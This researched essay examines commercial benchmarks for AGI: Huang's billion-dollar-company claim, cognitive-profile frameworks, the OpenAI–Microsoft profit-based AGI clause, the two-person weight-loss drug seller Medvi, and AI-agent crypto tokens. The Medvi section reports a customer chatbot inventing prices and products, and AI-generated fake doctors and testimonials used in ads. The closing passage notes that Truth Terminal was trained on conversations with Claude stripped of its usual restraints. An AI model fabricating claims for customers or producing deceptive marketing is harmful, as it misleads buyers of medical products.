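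Huxiu's *2026年AI独角兽加速* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes the most extreme cases: at least nine AI companies that passed a $1 billion valuation within six months of their founding, most of them without a product or revenue. Lin Junyang, who had led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, registered a company in May. By August it had raised about $220 million at a valuation of about $2 billion, without a product. Only one of the nine, a maker of robot hands, was profitable. Huxiu concludes that investors were paying for the founders' previous achievements, because the companies had little else to value.

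This makes a $1 billion valuation a strange test for an AI founder. If investors pay for a founder's record, an agent with excellent business judgement but no record may be unable to raise money, and the test would give a false negative. But the first agent to found a serious company would be famous, and investors might pay extra for that, as some offered to do for HustleGPT when it had earned $130. The valuation would then be high for reasons unrelated to how well the agent runs the business.

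### The best case for Huang

Huang's answer is easier to defend if AI founders are judged by the same rules as human ones. A human founder's company counts as a billion-dollar company even if it doesn't last. Webvan, an online grocer from the first internet boom, reached a valuation of several billion dollars and went bankrupt in 2001, but its founders had still started a company and run it for a while. Fridman specified a valuation but no minimum period, and Huang answered the question as Fridman had worded it.

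Huang could not say what the app would be, but he pointed out that he could not have predicted the hits of the internet era either, so it is also unfair to dismiss the example for that reason. Many of those companies had simple products, and by 2026 agents could write software of that complexity. If investors will also pay $2 billion for a company without a product, a capable agent may be closer to a $1 billion valuation than it seems.

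An agent would show considerable skill even if it succeeded on the scale Huang described for only two months. To run an app with a few billion users, it would have to keep the servers working, take payments in dozens of currencies, guard against fraud and deal with regulators, all by itself.

How much skill a billion-dollar success shows depends on how many agents tried. Huang spoke of a success "out of the blue", and of large numbers of people in China setting their agents to look for work and make money. If 100,000 agents each started with $100,000 and gambled at fair odds until they went broke or reached $1 billion, about ten would reach it, so one hit among 100,000 apps would be weak evidence of ability. With enough attempts, one may produce a fad by luck, but Huang's remark about Nvidia suggests he believes that no number of attempts would produce a company like his.

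So the exchange gives some support to the modest claim that an agent could create a product that briefly makes a fortune. Huang's claim that "we've achieved AGI" goes far beyond that, and he offered no other argument for it.

### Measuring abilities instead

Kahn reported a week after the podcast that few AI researchers accept Fridman's definition. It is narrower than most, since a person can build a successful business without every cognitive skill.

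Days before the podcast, Google DeepMind published a very different proposal. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will be unable to do some things most people can.

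They propose to test a system in three steps. Examiners first give it many previously secret tasks for each faculty, and an independent party checks the results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. The adults should be representative of the population, except that all have finished secondary school. Finally, the examiners work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten scores, for example the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning.

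An agent with that profile might well produce a hit app. Its weakness in learning would matter more later, when customers' tastes changed and it had to work out why sales were falling. A valuation combines the agent's strengths, weaknesses and luck with investors' mood in one number, while the profile shows each ability separately. According to Kahn, the DeepMind researchers suggest that a system should at least match the median person on all ten faculties before anyone calls it AGI.

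*A Definition of AGI* (2025), from a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, had already made a similar proposal. It defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It also uses ten components, based on a well-established theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of a single score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. A combined score has part of the same problem as a valuation, because a system can make up for a poor memory with excellent mathematics, although only a score of 100% counts as AGI. The latest version of computer scientist François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark, released in the same month as the podcast, instead puts agents in unfamiliar interactive environments, where they have to discover the goal for themselves and learn as they go.

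These tests also have gaps. Burnell and colleagues describe a method but give no results for any existing system, and they say that several faculties, including learning and social cognition, still lack good tests. They also recommend testing a whole system, with its built-in tools, because the model behaves differently by itself. The same model can therefore look more or less intelligent depending on the software around it. This problem would be severe for Fridman's company, because its "tools" would include human employees.

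More importantly, someone could do well on all ten sets of tasks and still run a company badly. Burnell and colleagues say their tests are no substitute for trying a system on the real work it is meant to do. They see the two kinds of test as complementary, with the cognitive scores helping to explain why a system fails in practice. A commercial test could therefore complement a profile by checking whether an agent can combine its abilities over months of work, provided that nobody treats the company's price as a measure of those abilities.

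### Has an AI founded such a company?

In September 2026 Huang declared for a second time that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that this followed OpenAI's unveiling of GPT-6 Astra, a model trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Huang has a commercial interest in such declarations, since Nvidia sells more chips when its customers believe that AI is advancing quickly. He may be right, but that interest is a reason to look for evidence beyond his word.

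Fortune (2026) pointed out that his second declaration left out the billion-dollar company. The analyst Gil Luria told the magazine that Astra could theoretically build one, but that this remained "a hypothetical" until somebody saw an agent alone, or one person with an AI model, build a billion-dollar business. Fortune also mentioned a stricter standard, a ten-point list by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage.

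No company founded and run by an AI is publicly known to have reached a valuation of $1 billion. The AI start-ups that quickly passed that mark in 2026 all had human founders, and investors backed many of them because of who the founders were. The closest claims are about companies where one person works with AI and about crypto tokens linked to AI agents, but the total value of a token is not the value of a company.

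Metaculus forecasters have considered a related question. In *When will the first company with a market cap above the given figures*, will_aldred (2024) asked them when an AI would openly serve as chief executive of such a company. The latest available forecast, from about September 2025, gave an expected date of August 2050 for a company worth $1 billion and June 2065 for one worth $1 trillion. Huang said "now" about 24 years before the first of these dates.

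However, the forecast deserves little weight because it came from only 18 people and predates the models of 2026. The 17 participants in an earlier Metaculus forecast on the same question were very uncertain. Their median was October 2054, but they gave a one in four chance to a date before March 2033 and the same chance to a date after July 2087.

The question also differs from Fridman's in requiring the AI to run the company openly. The date therefore depends partly on when boards and shareholders will accept a machine as chief executive and the law will allow it, which may be long after a machine could do the job. The question is much easier in another respect, because the AI does not have to found the company. Landymore reports in *Sam Altman Says That in a Few Years, a Whole Company Could...* that Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "Shame on me" if any other big company was the first to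 have an AI as its chief executive. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in the spring of 2026. If Altman handed his job to an AI, and private valuations counted, the company would pass the $1 billion mark as soon as the AI took over.

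## $100 billion in profit: the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest outside investor, agreed to a commercial test of AGI that, unlike Suleyman's or Fridman's, was contractually binding. Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had AI that could generate about $100 billion in profit for its early investors. OpenAI would make that profit by selling AI, so passing the test would not show that an AI can run a business.

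### Why the contract needed a definition

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that intended to build AGI for everyone's benefit. By 2019 it needed far more money for computing, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI said at the time that it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes this passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

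OpenAI meant to keep AGI out of its deal with Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* explains that OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access once it determined that OpenAI had reached AGI. The aim was to prevent one profit-driven company from controlling a technology that might change the world.

The contract therefore had to define AGI. The contract became public in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) shows that its definition was almost word for word the one in OpenAI's charter, a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". This works as a statement of purpose, but it is hard to tell on a given day whether a system meets it. A model might draft contracts better than most lawyers but be unable to repair a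 boiler. Whether it qualifies depends on whether physical work counts and whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages.

### Where the $100 billion came from

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, bringing its total to about $13 billion, and the two companies added a more specific definition of AGI. The Information reported the definition in December 2024 from documents OpenAI had given investors. In the wording that Willison reproduces, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, a later report called this definition "Sufficient AGI". OpenAI's board would decide whether its AI met the definition, but Microsoft had to approve the method.

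The maximum existed because OpenAI had capped its investors' returns in 2019 to protect the nonprofit's mission. In an email that GeekWire found in the court filings, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was "terribly constraining".

Microsoft's share made up most of the $100 billion. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, described in GeekWire's report on the trial, projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment. If Microsoft had invested half as much on the same terms, its maximum return would have been $46 billion, and a much less profitable AI would have counted as AGI.

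The threshold was also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to a footnote in the memo. Four increases would have taken Microsoft's $92 billion to about $191 billion, so an AI able to generate $150 billion could have counted as AGI in 2024 but not in 2028.

The $100 billion figure was reasonable as a contract term, because OpenAI would regain full control of its technology once it could pay its investors everything it had promised them. But it is a poor measure of intelligence, because the profit could come from a superhuman AI scientist or from chatbot subscriptions.

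### "Ability to generate"

The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarised the 2024 report as requiring OpenAI's systems to generate the returns, which is very different from requiring the "ability" to generate them. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it had earned $25 billion a year from then on, it would have reached $100 billion at the end of 2032, after Microsoft's rights were due to expire in 2030. A test of profit already earned would probably have been met too late to matter.

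A company that was still losing money could pass a test of ability based on a forecast. Suppose OpenAI's board announces that a new model can do the work of five million office workers. The board expects employers to pay $10,000 a year for each worker's worth of labour, and running the model costs $5,000 of that. The profit is $25 billion a year, or $100 billion in four years. If employers will pay only $6,000, the profit is $5 billion a year and the same total takes 20 years. The reported wording gives no time limit, so OpenAI could argue that the model passes in both cases. Microsoft, which had to approve the method, could dispute the price, the number of customers and the number of years.

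The wording fits Morris and colleagues' argument for measuring potential rather than deployment, and a capable model would still pass if regulators delayed it. But the test would then rely on a forecast instead of real customers.

### A pass without better AI

A chatbot with one billion users and a yearly profit of $25 from each would earn $25 billion a year and reach $100 billion in four years. That $25 is about a tenth of a year's ChatGPT subscription at the $20 a month OpenAI charged when it introduced the plan in 2023. The profit could come from advertisements and cheaper chips while the model stayed exactly the same. This would be a false positive, because the company would have found many customers without making its AI more capable. Under the "ability" wording, the chatbot would pass even sooner, once the board could convincingly forecast those four years of profit.

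A company can also raise its profit by ceasing to improve its AI. Suppose it takes in $60 billion a year, spends $20 billion on serving customers and the other $40 billion on developing new models, and so makes no profit. If it stops developing models and keeps its customers, it earns $40 billion a year and passes a test of $100 billion in earned profit in two and a half years. A rival that continues its research may have much better AI and still fail. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and the "ability" wording only partly avoids it, since the board would still have to decide how much future research spending to subtract.

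### A failure caused by competition

Suppose that AI can do all the bookkeeping for 100 million small businesses. The service is worth $1,000 a year to each business and costs $100 to provide. If only one company can offer it, that company can charge $900, make a profit of $80 billion a year and reach $100 billion in total profit in 15 months.

If five companies have equally capable models, none of them can charge $900 for long, because another will offer $850. They keep undercutting one another until the price is close to the cost, say $105. The five then share a profit of $500 million a year, or $100 million each, so each needs 1,000 years to reach $100 billion. The businesses together gain $89.5 billion a year, since each now gets $1,000 worth of bookkeeping for $105. The AI is just as capable as before, but its makers fail the test because nearly all the benefit goes to their customers.

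Real prices would probably not fall this far, because customers stay with products they know and models are rarely identical. Still, OpenAI has strong competitors. In April 2026 Willison described DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that by June Microsoft had its own advanced models and was free to compete directly with OpenAI. A company's profit depends on its AI's lead over rivals as well as the AI's quality, so if several companies built AGI at about the same time, it might never earn any of them $100 billion.

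The "ability" wording doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI's board could say that its model would earn $80 billion a year if it had no competitors, but Microsoft could reply that it does have competitors.

### Who wanted an early declaration

OpenAI had good reasons to declare AGI early. It was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or about $2.6 billion a year based on the $13 billion reported for 2025. Declaring AGI would essentially have stopped these payments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. It would also have freed OpenAI to offer its technology to Microsoft's competitors.

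Microsoft wanted to delay or prevent a declaration of AGI, and during the 2025 negotiations it tried to have the clause removed. According to The Decoder, one compromise under discussion was to replace AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a higher threshold that would presumably take longer to reach.

The two chief executives' public opinions, though possibly sincere, matched their companies' interests. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that AGI was close, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and said the real test would be the world economy growing 10% a year. Nadella's test has one advantage over a profit target, because it would count at least some of the gains that competition passes on to customers. It would also be extremely hard to pass, which suited Microsoft.

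OpenAI could use the clause as a threat even if it never declared AGI. A source told the Financial Times that the clause was "a negotiating chit" (quoted in Tom's Hardware), but also compared it to mutually assured destruction. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure before the end of 2025, and a $10 billion investment from the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on the restructuring. An early declaration might have freed OpenAI from Microsoft but left it short of money.

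### The expert panel

The companies reached a new agreement in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) called this a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely on the basis of one impressive model.

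The agreement also reduced what Microsoft would lose from a declaration of AGI. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Nadella confirmed in court that the early agreements had given Microsoft no rights to post-AGI technology (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Microsoft also gained permission to pursue AGI on its own, which the old contract had reportedly forbidden until 2030.

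The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* pointed out that the companies had not published criteria for the panel's decision or said who would serve on it. If the experts used the charter's definition, one who counted physical work and one who counted only office work could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. They could hardly use the old profit test, because the agreement had removed the cap on Microsoft's returns, and that cap had set how much profit the AI had to be able to generate.

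The panel also could not have acted if OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to say so. Under the announced terms, it would begin work only after OpenAI declared AGI, so the only mistake it could correct was a premature declaration.

Reuters contrasts the arrangement with catastrophe bonds, which pay out to insurers after disasters such as hurricanes. After vague terms led to long legal disputes, the industry moved towards measurements such as the wind speed at a particular place. Wind speed is a good trigger because everyone can observe it and neither side can change it. Earned profit is also easy to observe, but OpenAI could change it by spending more or less on research, and the ability to earn profit is not directly observable.

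### What changed in April 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and its process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again, and OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took this to mean the AGI clause was gone.

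The two announcements show what happened to each of the terms that had depended on AGI:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Access to OpenAI's models through cloud providers | Only through Microsoft's Azure for developers' direct access, until AGI | Any cloud provider, with Azure normally first |
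| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | No change announced |

The companies settled the first three terms without agreeing on what AGI is. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights immediately, and OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by declaring AGI. The Information put the limit on those payments at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. At 20% of revenue, OpenAI would reach that limit after taking in $190 billion, a figure an accountant can check without having to define AGI.

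The research rights are less clear. If the October term is still in force, a verified declaration could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential methods before 2030, so the panel might still have a purpose.

OpenAI may also have a new reason to declare AGI early. Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI, announced in February 2026, could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. Declaring AGI would have saved OpenAI money under the old Microsoft contract, but it would bring in new money under a condition like this one.

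## The one-person billion-dollar company

Sam Altman has described a test with the same target as Fridman's but with a human in charge. In this test, one person builds a company worth $1 billion without hiring staff, using AI to do the work employees would otherwise do.

### A bet among executives

*Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* (Confino, 2024) reports that Altman told Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, about a betting pool in his group chat with other technology executives on the first year there would be "a one-person billion-dollar company". Altman said such a company "would have been unimaginable without AI and now will happen." Confino took him to mean a company valued at $1 billion whose founder has no employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later predicted with 70-80% confidence that it would happen in 2026.

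The idea is to measure what AI can do by how few people a company needs. Companies usually hire as they grow, because somebody has to write the software, answer the customers and pay the suppliers. If a company that would once have needed 500 employees manages with one, AI seems to have done the work of the other 499.

This conclusion holds only if such companies needed so many people before, and a few did not. In 2008 the dating site Plenty of Fish made $10 million in profit with its founder, Markus Frind, as its only employee. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. Generative AI played no part in either case. Plenty of Fish had about 75 employees by the time Frind sold it for $575 million in 2015, so its headcount depends heavily on when it is measured.

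The conclusion also holds only if nobody outside the company does the missing employees' work. Dan Sutera, a co-founder of the website design start-up Muse, told Confino that some founders would qualify on a technicality, by using contractors for design and coding that neither they nor the AI could do, and that he would put "an asterisk" next to their names.

The investor Alex Gurevich expected the first one-person billion-dollar company to make consumer software, which a founder can build once and then update, or to sell goods directly to consumers online. He thought it probably would not be an AI company. Vasant Dhar, a New York University professor who studies trust in AI, doubted that founders would hand their most critical tasks to AI. An error in a contract with a major client, for example, could ruin a young company.

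### Medvi

The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026) reprints the best-known claim of success, a profile that The New York Times published on April 2, 2026. Matthew Gallagher launched Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, from his house in Los Angeles in September 2024, after spending two months and $20,000 on it. He used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to help build the website, Midjourney and Runway to make pictures and videos for the site and advertisements, and a chatbot to answer customers.

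Medvi gained 300 customers in its first month, 1,000 more in its second and 250,000 by the end of 2025. In 2025 it had sales of $401 million and a net profit of $65 million, a margin of 16.2%. The Times examined the company's accounts to verify its revenue and profits. Medvi had two employees, Gallagher and his younger brother Elliot.

The "$1.8 billion" in the headline is Medvi's projected revenue for 2026, not its valuation. Gallagher said the company was taking in more than $3 million a day, which comes to about $1.1 billion a year, so the projection seems to assume substantial further growth. The profile acknowledged that Medvi had raised no outside money and had "no official valuation". Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* complained that this admission was buried deep in the article.

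Medvi may nevertheless have been worth $1 billion. That would have been about 15 times its 2025 profit, which is not outlandish for a company growing so fast. But a buyer would also have wanted to know how long the profit could last, and that depended largely on regulators and courts.

Altman wrote to the Times that he appeared to have won his bet and "would like to meet the guy" who had done it. Gallagher had used a product from Altman's company, among other tools.

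### The warning letter, the advertisements and the lawsuits

Medvi's main products are GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a hormone that reduces appetite. The best known are semaglutide (Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound). Medvi sells compounded versions, which pharmacies mix themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, does not approve compounded drugs.

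The profile did not mention a warning letter that the FDA had sent Medvi on February 20, six weeks before it was published. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the FDA objected that medvi.io falsely suggested Medvi compounded the drugs itself. The FDA also said that phrases such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" falsely implied it had approved or evaluated Medvi's versions. If Medvi did not correct these claims, the FDA could seize products or seek a court order.

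The letter does not prove that Medvi was worse than its competitors. Venable's *FDA’s Latest GLP 1 Crackdown* (2026) describes 30 similar letters to telehealth companies that the FDA announced on March 3.

Gallagher replied on April 8 that medvi.io belonged to an affiliate marketer. He said the affiliate's site contained outdated text and that his own company, at medvi.org, had "never received a letter from the FDA". Buntz points out that the FDA had addressed its letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi". Harrison Dupré, in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, adds that in 2025 medvi.io carried no notice that it was an affiliate's site and gave a medvi.org address for enquiries. Medvi did not answer when Harrison Dupré asked who the affiliate was and when it had taken over the site. Medvi.org was showing the same Medvi-labelled bottles in December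 2025, so Gallagher's reply does not resolve the FDA's complaint even if an affiliate owned medvi.io.

The profile said that Medvi had begun with altered before-and-after photographs of strangers but that Gallagher had since replaced them with pictures of real customers. Harrison Dupré disputes this. Techdirt recounts that in March 2026 medvi.org still displayed patients with the same names and weight losses as before but different bodies and faces, and that some of the new pictures showed signs of AI generation.

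Many of the doctors in advertisements for Medvi also appear not to exist. On April 3, Buntz found more than 5,000 active advertisements on Meta's platforms, many on the pages of apparently invented physicians, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Gallagher told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising went through affiliates and that the company required affiliates to disclose any AI doctors or not use them. After Business Insider's questions, the number of advertisements fell to about 2,800. In his April statement, Gallagher said that he had only recently learned of the apparently AI-generated doctors and that Medvi now prohibited them. Yet Medvi's website already had a fine-print warning that people in its advertisements "may be actors or AI portraying doctors".

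A class action filed in California on March 20 accuses Medvi of profiting from affiliates' spam. It seeks $1,000 per illegal email for at least 100,000 people. If each person received one illegal email and the court awarded the full amount, Medvi would owe at least $100 million, more than its 2025 profit.

In another lawsuit, from November 2025, a buyer of tirzepatide tablets alleges that digestive enzymes destroy the drug before it can reach the bloodstream. The plaintiff bought the tablets through Medvi but sued a pharmacy and OpenLoop Health, the company behind the service, rather than Medvi. Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* also mentions that consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in September 2025 to investigate Medvi and five other telehealth companies.

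Regulators continued to pursue the industry after the profile appeared. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA takes aim at misleading online claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2026) reports 25 more warning letters on June 16. In July the FTC sued Hims & Hers, a much larger rival of Medvi with thousands of employees, over alleged privacy violations and deceptive billing. Hims & Hers called the claims "baseless" (Hughes, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*, 2026).

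Medvi was still selling through affiliates that summer. *MEDVi QUAD ED Reviews 2026* (2026), a June 29 advertisement for its erectile dysfunction drug, contains affiliate links. By early December 2026 there seemed to be no public report of a judgment in the spam case. The $1.8 billion was still a projection because the year was not over.

### Who did Medvi's work

EMARKETER's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* describes Medvi as a middleman. Medvi finds customers and runs the website, while other companies provide the medical care and deliver the drugs. CareValidate, one of these companies, rents out software and a network of online doctors to anyone who wants to sell prescription drugs. OpenLoop provides a similar service.

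The Times profile gives enough detail to show who did each kind of work:

| Work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Software and website | Gallagher with AI tools, and later two contract engineers |
| Advertising | Gallagher with AI image and video generators, media agencies, and affiliates |
| Customer service | A chatbot and Gallagher's own phone, and later call-handling programs from CareValidate and OpenLoop |
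| Doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance | CareValidate, OpenLoop and their partners |
| Law and accounts | An online legal site and AI accounting tools at first, then a law firm and an accounting firm |
| Choosing the market, the partners and new products | Gallagher |

Most of these people don't appear in Medvi's headcount. Suppose a candle shop dismisses nine of its ten employees, then pays an agency that hires the same nine to make the same candles. The shop's headcount falls by 90%, even though AI does none of the work.

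Medvi's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much work it paid other companies to do. It received $401 million and spent about $336 million of it on platform fees, marketing and software. Much of that spending must have paid for drugs and advertising space. But if even a quarter of it paid wages at other companies, at an average cost of $100,000 per worker, it supported about 840 full-time jobs.

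Revenue per employee also overstates how much a middleman's staff produce. A trader who buys $1 billion worth of gold and resells it for 1% more has sales of $1.01 billion and may need no staff. Medvi added far more value to what it bought than this trader does, as its margin shows, but its revenue still includes what customers paid for drugs and doctors' time, which its two employees didn't supply.

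How Gallagher handled legal work and accounting fits Dhar's prediction. As Medvi grew and mistakes became more expensive, he moved from AI accounting tools to an accounting firm, and from a legal website to a law firm. Medvi's headcount did not change, so it did not reflect the shift from AI to people in accounting.

### How much of the growth was due to AI

Medvi began selling GLP-1 drugs when many Americans wanted them cheaply and without visiting a doctor. It also happened to benefit from a legal exception. Buntz explains that American pharmacies generally may not copy approved drugs but may compound them in some circumstances, including during a shortage. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024, three months after Medvi opened, and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. Many sellers then added ingredients such as vitamin B12 and argued that the result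 was no longer a copy. On April 1, 2026, the day before the Times profile appeared, the FDA said that such a mixture might still count as a copy.

In February 2026, Medvi began selling drugs for erectile dysfunction and other men's health products, and Gallagher said that this business gained 50,000 customers in its first month. That is some evidence that Medvi can sell more than one class of drug. However, it already had hundreds of thousands of customers to advertise to by then, and it was again entering an online market that Hims & Hers had spent years building.

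The complaint about the tirzepatide tablets describes Medvi as one of dozens of online shops that used OpenLoop's services. All of them could have subscribed to ChatGPT and Midjourney, and some probably did. If Medvi grew much faster than the rest, access to AI cannot be the whole reason. Gallagher may have been better at marketing, more willing to take legal risks, or luckier. There is also a selection effect, because the Times chose to profile Medvi for its success.

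Comparing Medvi with Gallagher's earlier company does not isolate the effect of AI, because he also changed his product, market and suppliers, and had eight more years of experience. Watch Gang, which he founded in 2016 to sell wristwatches by subscription, employed 60 people and never made a profit, whereas Medvi made $65 million in a year with two people. A founder who moved from watches to weight-loss drugs in 2024 might well have done better even without AI.

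He told the Times that he works on Medvi nearly all the time he is not sleeping, showering or with his two children. He chose the drugs, found the partners and decided to expand into meals and men's health. Kobie Fuller, an investor who has advised him, credits his combination of marketing knowledge and skill with AI. A person runs Medvi with AI, and the AI had little autonomy in the most important decisions.

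### What AI probably did replace

Medvi's small headcount is still remarkable. Hims & Hers had 2,442 employees in 2025 and revenue of $2.4 billion, or about $1 million per employee. At that rate, Medvi's sales would have required about 400 people. PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here* notes that Medvi's profit margin was also nearly three times Hims & Hers's 5.5%. Medvi probably would not have kept so much more of its revenue if it had just paid other companies to employ the same number of people at the same cost.

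Outsourcing does not explain the whole difference in headcount either. Hims & Hers also uses a network of online doctors, some of whom may not be on its payroll. And Medvi kept the branding, website, checkout and much of the advertising in-house. A company of its size would once have needed programmers, designers, copywriters and a large support department for this work. If 250,000 customers each get in touch four times a year, for ten minutes each time, answering them is full-time work for about 100 people.

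The chatbot sometimes invented prices, which Gallagher honoured, and told customers that Medvi sold hair-loss drugs when it did not. It transferred anyone who wanted a human to his mobile phone, and he took more than 1,000 calls before sending such calls to his partners' systems. PYMNTS concludes that the founder of a one-person company becomes the only person who can step in when anything fails. Even so, 1,000 calls is very few for a company that was gaining customers by the hundred thousand.

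Techdirt argues that Medvi's success had very little to do with AI and a lot to do with deceptive marketing, but it also says that AI produced fake doctors and testimonials faster and more cheaply than any human team could have. If that is right, AI did replace a great deal of labour, but much of that labour was dishonest. A company's headcount doesn't show whether its AI wrote accurate advertisements or invented doctors. A human design team might have refused to invent them, in which case some of Medvi's savings came from having nobody to object. Under Suleyman's requirement that an AI make its money legally, evaluators would at least have to consider how the money was made.

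Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* proposes a stricter standard, that AI truly replaces employees when it does their work the day after they are laid off. Medvi cannot meet this standard because it never employed the people AI would have replaced. The standard seems too strict for new companies, since a founder who never needs to hire a copywriter saves as much labour as one who dismisses a copywriter.

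A fairer comparison would count all the hours people work per customer, whoever pays them, at Medvi and at an older company that sells the same drugs. Medvi's count would include the Gallagher brothers, engineers, agencies, affiliates, doctors and pharmacists. If Medvi and its suppliers needed half as many hours per customer, that would be good evidence that its methods, including its use of AI, save labour. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

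### How forecasters wrote the rules

Forecasting sites had to turn Altman's phrase into a question with a definite answer. Metaculus' *Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation* (2025) opened in July 2025 and has a deadline of 2030. In November 2025, the latest forecast available, its 60 forecasters put the chance at 6%, the same as in September. Amodei had given at least a 70% chance that something very similar would happen more than three years before that deadline.

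The forecast predates the publicity about Medvi, which may have changed some minds. It was also less than half the 13% that Metaculus forecasters then gave an AI for passing Suleyman's test by the same deadline. A human founder can step in when the AI gets stuck, which should make the one-person company easier to achieve, but $1 billion is a much higher target than $1 million, and a founder nearing it has good reason to hire someone. James Currier, an investor who expects companies of three people rather than one, told Confino that solitary founders become lonely and make bad decisions. A founder might therefore hire a colleague even if AI could do all the work, and the test would then produce a false negative.

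Manifold's *What will be the first one-person company to reach a $1 billion* asks which company will get there first and has more detailed rules. Its author calls independent contractors "the biggest loophole". A company may use contractors in the usual way, but it does not qualify if they substitute for employees, and the author decides which is the case. The valuation must come from a funding round, the company's share price on a stock exchange, or sales of its shares on a private market.

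The contractor rule is sensible but hard to apply. An outside lawyer who spends two hours on a lease is a normal contractor, but a programmer who works full time for three years is effectively an employee. Medvi's two contract engineers could be either, depending on their hours. The rule is also worded only for contractors, so it is unclear whether it applies to a company like OpenLoop, which supplies a whole medical service through its own staff and partners.

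Medvi did not count under either site's question, because it had no valuation. Whether it met the headcount requirement is less clear. The Times described Medvi as having two employees but also called Elliot Gallagher his brother's "only employee". If founders do not count as employees, Medvi had one employee, the number Metaculus requires. It would still have failed Altman's version as Confino understood it, which allows the founder no employees.

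Gallagher could have supplied the missing $1 billion valuation by selling 1% of Medvi to a willing investor for $10 million. The sale would not have made Medvi's AI any more capable, but it would have given a Metaculus forecaster a serious case that the test had been passed.

In June 2026 Manifold's question was still open, and Medvi was not among the answers. Traders gave "Other" a 75% chance, but there were too few traders for this to mean much. One commenter suggested Polsia, a single-founder company that had just raised money at a $250 million valuation. By early December no one-person company seemed to have publicly reached $1 billion, with less than four weeks left for Amodei's prediction to come true.

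## Crypto tokens tied to AI agents

At least two crypto tokens tied to AI agents have passed $1 billion in market value, GOAT in November 2024 and ai16z the following month. They are the closest examples so far of a billion-dollar market value attached to an AI agent. A token is a tradable entry in a public ledger, and its market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. Newspapers calculate start-up valuations in much the same way. However, neither token was a share in a company, and people created both, rather than the AI agents.

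### Truth Terminal and GOAT

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, released the chatbot Truth Terminal on X in the spring of 2024. In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) explains that Ayrey further trained an open model, Llama 70b, on his own conversations with a version of Claude without its usual restraints. Many of the chatbot's posts promoted the "Goatse Gospel", a joke religion named after an obscene internet meme.

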